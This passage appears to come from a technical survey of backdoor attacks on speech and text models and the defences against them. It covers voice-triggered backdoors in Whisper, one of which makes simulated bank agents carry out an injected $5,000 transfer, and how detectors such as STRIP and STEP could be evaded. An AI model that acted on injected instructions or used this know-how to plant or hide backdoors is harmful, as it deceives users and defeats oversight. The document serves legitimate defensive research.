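Success also depended on the person. With four other actors, the backdoor in Whisper-medium worked on 50% to 68% of recordings. False activations were more common for similar voices and reached 10.9% among the speakers who sounded most like Naomi Watts. When the researchers limited Dench's recordings to telephone frequencies, average success fell to 53%, and the spread was so large that the backdoor must have failed almost completely in one of the three runs.

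The attacker can also do more than make the model print a fixed phrase. One version of the attack reversed the meaning of what Dench said by adding or removing "not". It succeeded on 35% of suitable recordings, against 3.4% for the unaltered model. Without the first phase, it succeeded on 12.6%. Another version made Whisper-medium end the transcript with an instruction to transfer $5,000, which worked on 93% of her recordings. When AI agents received these transcripts as requests in a simulated bank, they made the transfer in 48% to 82% of the cases tested, depending on the agent.

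The researchers then fine-tuned backdoored models on clean speech, using two of the other targets. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked.

| Model and target | Before | After VoxPopuli | After speech from the target's collection, without the target | After the same collection, with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Whisper-medium, Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
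| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0% |

Fine-tuning on any of the three data sets practically removed the backdoor from Whisper. In Qwen, only correctly labelled speech from the target removed it reliably, and a user who doesn't know about the backdoor has no reason to include that person's voice. *You Are the Trigger* lists as a limitation that the backdoor does not survive clean fine-tuning, but its figures support this only for Whisper. Its attacker also does not prepare the backdoor to survive fine-tuning, whereas Kurita and colleagues did this for text, so a backdoor in Whisper might last longer if the attacker planned for it.

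## Detecting and removing backdoors in text and speech models

Fine-tuning on clean data removes some backdoors but not others, and a user who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether it worked. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of a backdoor that a defender can find without knowing the trigger. The available methods depend on whether the defender has the training data, can screen inputs sent to the model, or has only the model.

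### With the training data

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for poisoned examples in the network's activations, because a poisoned review and a genuine one can receive the same label for different reasons. The defender trains the model on the suspect data, runs every training example through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. For each class, the defender then reduces each example's activations to ten numbers and uses k-means, a standard algorithm, to split the class into two groups of similar examples.

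K-means always produces two groups, even from clean data, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable check was to train a new model without the suspect group, then use it to label that group's examples. If more examples switch to some other label than keep their original one, the defender treats the group as poisoned. Comparing the sizes of the groups needs less computation, and works because clean classes tend to split more evenly.

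For text, Chen and colleagues used the type of film-review classifier that WildML describes. They added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of some positive reviews, labelled them negative and put them in the training set. The method split the negative class without error into 4,798 genuine and 479 poisoned reviews. A new model trained without the poisoned reviews labelled 95% of them positive. The most typical words in the poisoned group included "good", "fun" and the signature, which would make most people suspicious of a set of negative reviews.

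This was an easy test because the trigger was an invented word in a fixed position and the poisoned reviews made up about 4.8% of the training set, if the classes were otherwise equal in size. Dai and Chen needed only 100 relabelled reviews, about 2% of their target class. With so few, k-means might split the genuine reviews by some natural difference and leave the poisoned ones mixed into one cluster. Chen and colleagues call their text experiment an initial exploration, and its perfect score comes from one data set and one trigger.

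After finding the poisoned examples, the defender can delete them and retrain the model. A faster repair is to correct their labels and continue training on them. Chen and colleagues tested this repair only on handwritten digits. With a third of the data poisoned, it took 14 passes through the corrected examples, compared with 80 passes through the full data set when training from scratch. Error rates on a mixture of clean and stamped digits fell from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

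Retraining a model to check a group of training examples works only if the poisoned ones are mislabeled. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples belong to the target class, so the new model would assign them the same labels. The method also can't find a backdoor that an attacker planted by altering the finished model, because the training data then contains no poisoned examples.

Chen and Dai designed backdoor keyword identification against their own LSTM attack. It looks for a word that has an unusually strong effect on the model in many reviews with the same label. The defender scores each word in a training review by adding two changes in the LSTM's hidden state, which is its output after each word:

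word score = largest change as the LSTM reads the word + largest change in the final state if the word is deleted

"Largest change" means the biggest change in any one of the numbers that make up the state. The defender keeps the five highest-scoring words from each review, notes the review's label, and ranks each combination of word and label by

average score × log₁₀(count) × log₁₀((0.1 × n)² / count)

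where count is the number of reviews in which the word made the top five and n is the number of training reviews. The two logarithms favour words that are neither very rare nor very common. With 25,000 reviews, their product is 0 for a word that made the top five once, 2.0 for a count of two, 11.1 for 500 and 11.5 for the best possible count, 2,500. The defender takes the word at the top of the ranking, deletes every review that has it among its five keywords, and retrains the model.

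Chen and Dai planted backdoors in 24 LSTMs, using six trigger sentences on each of four data sets. They poisoned 2% of the IMDB film review data, and the triggers worked on 98% to nearly 100% of the reviews that contained them. The table shows how well the defence worked on the IMDB data.

| Trigger sentence | Word found | Poisoned reviews deleted | Deleted reviews that were poisoned | Attack success after retraining |
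|---|---|---|---|---|
| "time flies like an arrow" | flies | 98.4% | 97.4% | 14.7% |
| "it caught a lot of people's attention" | caught | 99.2% | 96.3% | 9.7% |
| "it includes the following aspects" | includes | 99.4% | 92.0% | 12.6% |
| "no cross, no crown" | cross | 98.0% | 99.4% | 14.7% |
| "it's never too late to mend" | late | 100% | 90.4% | 11.7% |
| "bind the sack before it be full" | bind | 99.6% | 99.6% | 14.0% |

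The remaining success rate of 10% to 15% probably reflects ordinary mistakes rather than a weakened backdoor, because the clean model mislabels 13.3% of ordinary reviews. Running the clean model on the stamped reviews would show whether this is right, but Chen and Dai do not report that test.

The method always finds a top-ranked word, even when nobody has poisoned the data, so it deleted 0.9% to 6.9% of the examples in the four clean data sets. Accuracy after retraining fell by 0.2 to 1.0 points on three of them and by 3.1 points on the fourth, a set of newsgroup posts. The 3.1-point drop is larger than the loss caused by most of the backdoors in this report, though Chen and Dai consider all these differences small.

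They assume that the attacker plants only one backdoor and that the poisoned examples share an influential word. A small number of poisoned reviews should not be a problem in itself. For 100 poisoned reviews among 10,000, the product of the two logarithms is 8, compared with a maximum of 9. Triggers without a fixed word are harder to remove. The context-aware words in *BadNL* differ from review to review, and the *Hidden Killer* trigger is a sentence structure, so deleting the reviews that contain any one word would probably leave many poisoned examples behind.

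### With the deployed model and its inputs

A user who downloaded a finished model can screen the inputs that reach it. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, do this with STRIP-ViTA, which extends their earlier image defence STRIP to text and audio. The defender makes 100 copies of an incoming input, disturbs each one heavily and runs them all through the model. Disturbing an ordinary review should lower the classifier's confidence in its label. If the review contains a trigger that works in any text, confidence should stay high as long as enough of the trigger survives.

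For text, the defender replaces 70% of the words in each copy with characteristic words from another review. For audio, the defender mixes in another recording. The model's uncertainty about a copy is the entropy of its prediction:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

The sum runs over the classes, and p is the probability the model assigns to each. With two classes, entropy is 0 if the model assigns all the probability to one class and 1 if it assigns equal probability to both. The defender averages the entropy over the copies and flags the input if the average is below a threshold. To set the threshold, the defender measures entropy on clean inputs and decides how many of them may be wrongly flagged.

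The following example uses four copies of each review. The numbers are invented probabilities that the review is positive.

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped review | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary review A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary review B | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

For their film-review classifier, Gao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.29 to reject 3% of clean inputs. At that threshold, the defender would correctly flag the stamped review and accept review A. The defender would also flag review B, even though its label changes from copy to copy, because the formula measures how unsure the model is about each copy, not whether the copies receive different labels.

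Gao and colleagues made their test backdoors on the assumption that the attacker controls training. Their trigger for film reviews was seven unrelated words, including "jerky" and "tents", each at a fixed place in a 100-word input. They poisoned 600 of 25,000 reviews. For a second text task, sorting complaints about financial products into ten classes, they used a trigger of ten words. For speech, they mixed random noise into recordings of spoken digits. The triggers worked on at least 98% of the inputs that contained them, and the backdoored models' accuracy on clean inputs stayed within 0.3 points of the clean models'.

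| Model | Stamped inputs missed, rejecting 3% of clean inputs | Stamped inputs missed, rejecting 1% of clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM | 2.05% | 7.10% |
| Complaints, LSTM | 3.50% | 19.6% |
| Complaints, convolutional | 0.15% | 6.10% |
| Spoken digits, convolutional on the sound wave | 5.30% | 7.10% |
| Spoken digits, convolutional on the spectrogram | 5.45% | 7.80% |

In their abstract, Gao and colleagues cover 28 backdoored models for text, audio and images, and report average miss rates of 1.1% for text and 3.55% for audio when the defender rejects 3% of clean inputs. The detailed results don't support those averages. The three text models in the table average 1.9%, and 1.1% is the average of only the two better ones. The 3.55% is the result for one audio model after excluding recordings that contained the trigger but didn't activate the backdoor. With the same exclusion,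 the miss rate for the other audio model is 5.45%.

The film-review result also depends on a refinement for two-class tasks. If the model labels the incoming review negative, the defender takes replacement words only from positive reviews, and vice versa. Without this step, the method missed 10.3% of reviews containing the trigger.

A 3% rejection rate for clean inputs may be too high for a busy service. If the service received a million ordinary reviews and 100 that contained the trigger, it would catch about 98 of the 100 but also reject 30,000 ordinary ones, so only about one flagged review in 300 would contain the trigger. The extra computation is more manageable, since checking a film review with 20 copies took about four times as long as classifying it normally.

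The method assumes that the trigger works in almost any input. Gao and colleagues leave detecting triggers that work only on certain classes as an open problem. The backdoor in *Fine-Pruning* that makes a model label each spoken digit as the next one should also be hard to detect. The model still has to recognise the digit, which is difficult when another recording is mixed in.

For text, the method also works only if part of the trigger can activate the backdoor. Replacing 70 of 100 words leaves only about two of the seven trigger words in an average copy, so the detector relies on the backdoor responding to fragments. Yang and colleagues trained their three-word backdoor not to respond to fragments. All three words would survive in only about one copy in 40, and the other copies would look much like copies of an ordinary review. Gao and colleagues did not test such a backdoor, but the calculation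 suggests that reducing false triggers also helps an attacker avoid this defence.

A simpler defence for text, ONION (2020), removes suspicious words from an input before the model classifies it. It uses much the same word-deletion test as Yang and colleagues, so it should catch rare trigger words but miss most trigger sentences.

### Triggers that are too stable or too fragile

Newer speech triggers change the whole recording, and mixing in a second recording can destroy them. The model's prediction then becomes uncertain, so the detector accepts the input. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore use two tests in *STEP*. Like Gao and colleagues, they mix each recording with others and look for labels that are too stable. They also make milder changes that should leave the words and the speaker recognisable, such as adding noise or echo, cutting high frequencies or changing the speed.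 If the label changes too easily in this second test, the recording may contain a fragile trigger.

The detector needs only the model's final label, not its probabilities. It mixes the recording with five others at each of three volumes and records the fraction of mixtures at each volume that change the label, so four changes out of five give 0.8. It also applies eleven milder distortions and records whether each one changes the label. The defender trains one anomaly detector for each kind of test, using only ordinary recordings, and then combines the two scores, giving more weight to the one that varies less on ordinary recordings. If the variances are 0.01 and 0.03, the weights are three quarters and one quarter.

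Wang and colleagues planted seven backdoors in a network that identifies which of 251 people is speaking. They poisoned 20% of the training data, and every trigger worked at least 95.8% of the time. They measured detection by the AUROC (also called the AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen recording with a trigger gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%.

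| Trigger | STRIP | STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Audible tone | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| Ultrasonic tone | 99.97% | 100% |
| Environmental sound | 100% | 99.85% |
| Raised pitch with a hidden signal | 91.61% | 97.34% |
| Stylistic change to the whole recording | 88.42% | 94.96% |
| Emotional tone of voice | 76.56% | 97.65% |
| Echo of a particular room | 76.23% | 95.67% |
| Average | 90.39% | 97.92% |

STRIP matches STEP on added sounds but does much worse on emotion and echo, as expected from its assumption about strong triggers. Another image defence, SCALE-UP, checks whether predictions stay the same when the defender scales up the input's values. It does no better than guessing here, because speech models usually adjust every recording to a standard volume first.

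The average of 97.92% is for recognising speakers. For spoken commands, STEP averaged 97.5% with the same type of network, 92.6% with a convolutional network and 91.5% with a recurrent one. If the defender sets the threshold so that false alarms and misses occur at the same rate, that rate is 4.4%, 10.6% and 11.7% respectively. At that threshold, a voice assistant with the recurrent network would reject about one ordinary command in nine.

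Wang and colleagues also played stamped recordings through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and re-recorded them with three phones. STEP flagged every recording on which the attack still worked. The test used ten recordings for each combination of trigger, task and phone, which is enough to show that detection over the air is possible but too few to measure the miss rate precisely.

Most of the attacks on speech commands described earlier poisoned far less than 20% of the data. Heavier poisoning probably makes a trigger more dominant and therefore easier to detect. An attacker who knew about STEP could also train on distorted copies of the stamped recordings, so that the trigger survives mild changes. The attacker could add heavily mixed copies with their correct labels, so that the trigger fails under strong changes. The trigger might then be about as robust as ordinary speech.

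STEP's tests cover models that assign one of a fixed set of labels and models that accept or reject a speaker. Transcription is harder to check this way, because mild noise can change a word in a long transcript even if the model has no backdoor.

A similar test for text could paraphrase each review, which should preserve the sentiment but might destroy a trigger sentence or an unusual sentence structure. However, paraphrasing programs sometimes change the meaning, as the garbled examples in *Hidden Killer* show. Recent studies of defences for language models concentrate on repairing the model. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) removes parts of it, and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) trains it further to forget the trigger.

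### With only the model

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, train a classifier that takes another model as input and scores how likely it is to contain a backdoor. The defender needs a small clean data set for the same task, but not the original training data or any inputs containing the trigger.

The defender first uses this small data set to train 2,048 clean models and 2,048 backdoored ones. Each backdoored model has its own randomly chosen trigger, target class and poisoning rate. The stamping formula is

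stamped input = (1 − m) × x + m × ((1 − α) × t + α × x)

where x is the ordinary input, t is the trigger, m is a mask that is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, and α sets how transparent the trigger is. With m = 1 and α = 0.9, a sound value of 0.5 and a trigger value of 0.1 give 0.46, so the trigger is faint.

The defender then sends the same ten inputs to every model and joins each model's outputs into one list, which has 100 numbers for a recogniser of ten commands. A small network learns to tell clean models from backdoored ones by these lists. The ten inputs start as random noise, and training adjusts them along with the network to make the two kinds of model easier to tell apart. To check a suspect model, the defender sends it the trained inputs and runs the network on the model's outputs to get a score.

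For text, the ten finished inputs are numbers that match no real words, so Xu and colleagues feed them directly into the classifier after its embedding layer. A defender therefore needs access to that layer for a text model, but only to the output probabilities for a speech model.

They tested the method on 256 clean models and 256 backdoored ones for each type of attack. The spoken-command triggers were either short sounds of 0.05 to 0.2 seconds or faint sounds that lasted for the whole recording, and the film-review triggers were one or two random words. They poisoned between 5% and 50% of the data. On average, the backdoored models' accuracy on clean inputs was within 0.3 points of the clean models', and the attacks succeeded between 97% and 99% of the time.

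The AUC was 99.90% for the short sounds, 99.83% for the faint ones and 89.23% for the film reviews. So a clean film-review model would look more suspicious than a backdoored one in about one in nine comparisons. The speech result is impressive because the defender's own recognisers, trained on a fiftieth of the original training data, reached only 66% accuracy, compared with 83% for the models under test.

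Xu and colleagues also adapted activation clustering to judge whole models. The adapted method reached an AUC of 88% on film reviews and 80% to 83% on spoken commands, well below the perfect separation that Chen and colleagues reported for their single text example. The tasks differ, since Chen and colleagues were looking for poisoned examples rather than models with backdoors, but Xu and colleagues tested hundreds of models with varied triggers.

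The method's main assumption is that the suspect backdoor resembles those in the defender's collection. The test triggers came from nearly the same random procedure as the training triggers, which favours the method. Xu and colleagues also tried attacks missing from the collection, including the 2018 trojaning method, and still reached an AUC of at least 92%, but they tested these only on images and, for one attack, electricity records. Triggers based on sentence structure or altered voices do not fit the stamping formula, and these results do not show whether the classifier would recognise them.

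Xu and colleagues left speech and text out of their trojaning test because the attack's success rate was "usually low on other tasks". This is weak evidence against the 2018 results of Liu and colleagues, who reported success on both, because Xu and colleagues give no figures for these attempts and their speech recogniser was an LSTM, whereas Liu and colleagues attacked a convolutional network.

An attacker who has a copy of the defender's classifier can train a backdoored model to get a low score from it. This always worked against the basic method. To prevent this, the defender can give the small network new random weights, keep them secret and adjust only the ten inputs. The AUC was then 89% to 90% for spoken commands and 95% for film reviews against attackers who knew about this version but not the secret weights.

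Training thousands of models takes a lot of computation. For handwritten digits it took about 14 hours, after which checking one model took a few milliseconds. The method therefore suits a site that distributes many models for the same task better than someone who wants to check a single download.

Neural Cleanse, another 2019 method, needs no collection of models. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign every input to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, it may be the target of a backdoor. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse reached an AUC of 91% to 97% on spoken commands. It doesn't work on a sentiment classifier with only two classes, because the defender can't tell which class is the exception.

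In the trojaning study itself, Liu and colleagues propose the check that takes the least work. The user counts how many of the model's wrong answers on labelled test data fall in each class. The original face model's mistakes were spread almost evenly over the people it could identify, while the backdoored version misidentified noticeably more faces as the target person than as anyone else.

This should work well when the backdoor causes many extra errors. Suppose a clean recogniser of the ten spoken digits makes 10 errors in 1,000 recordings, and the backdoored version makes 32, with all the extra errors going to the target class. That class would then receive about 23 of the 32 errors, compared with about 3 if the errors were spread evenly.

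The check is much weaker for sentiment, and weakest against an attack that hardly lowers accuracy. Dai and Chen's clean model made 1,550 errors on 10,000 reviews, and their backdoored models averaged about 1,590. If the clean model's errors were split evenly between the two classes and the 40 extra errors all went to the target class, the totals would be 815 and 775. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Many clean classifiers also favour one label slightly, so even a larger imbalance would not prove there was a backdoor.
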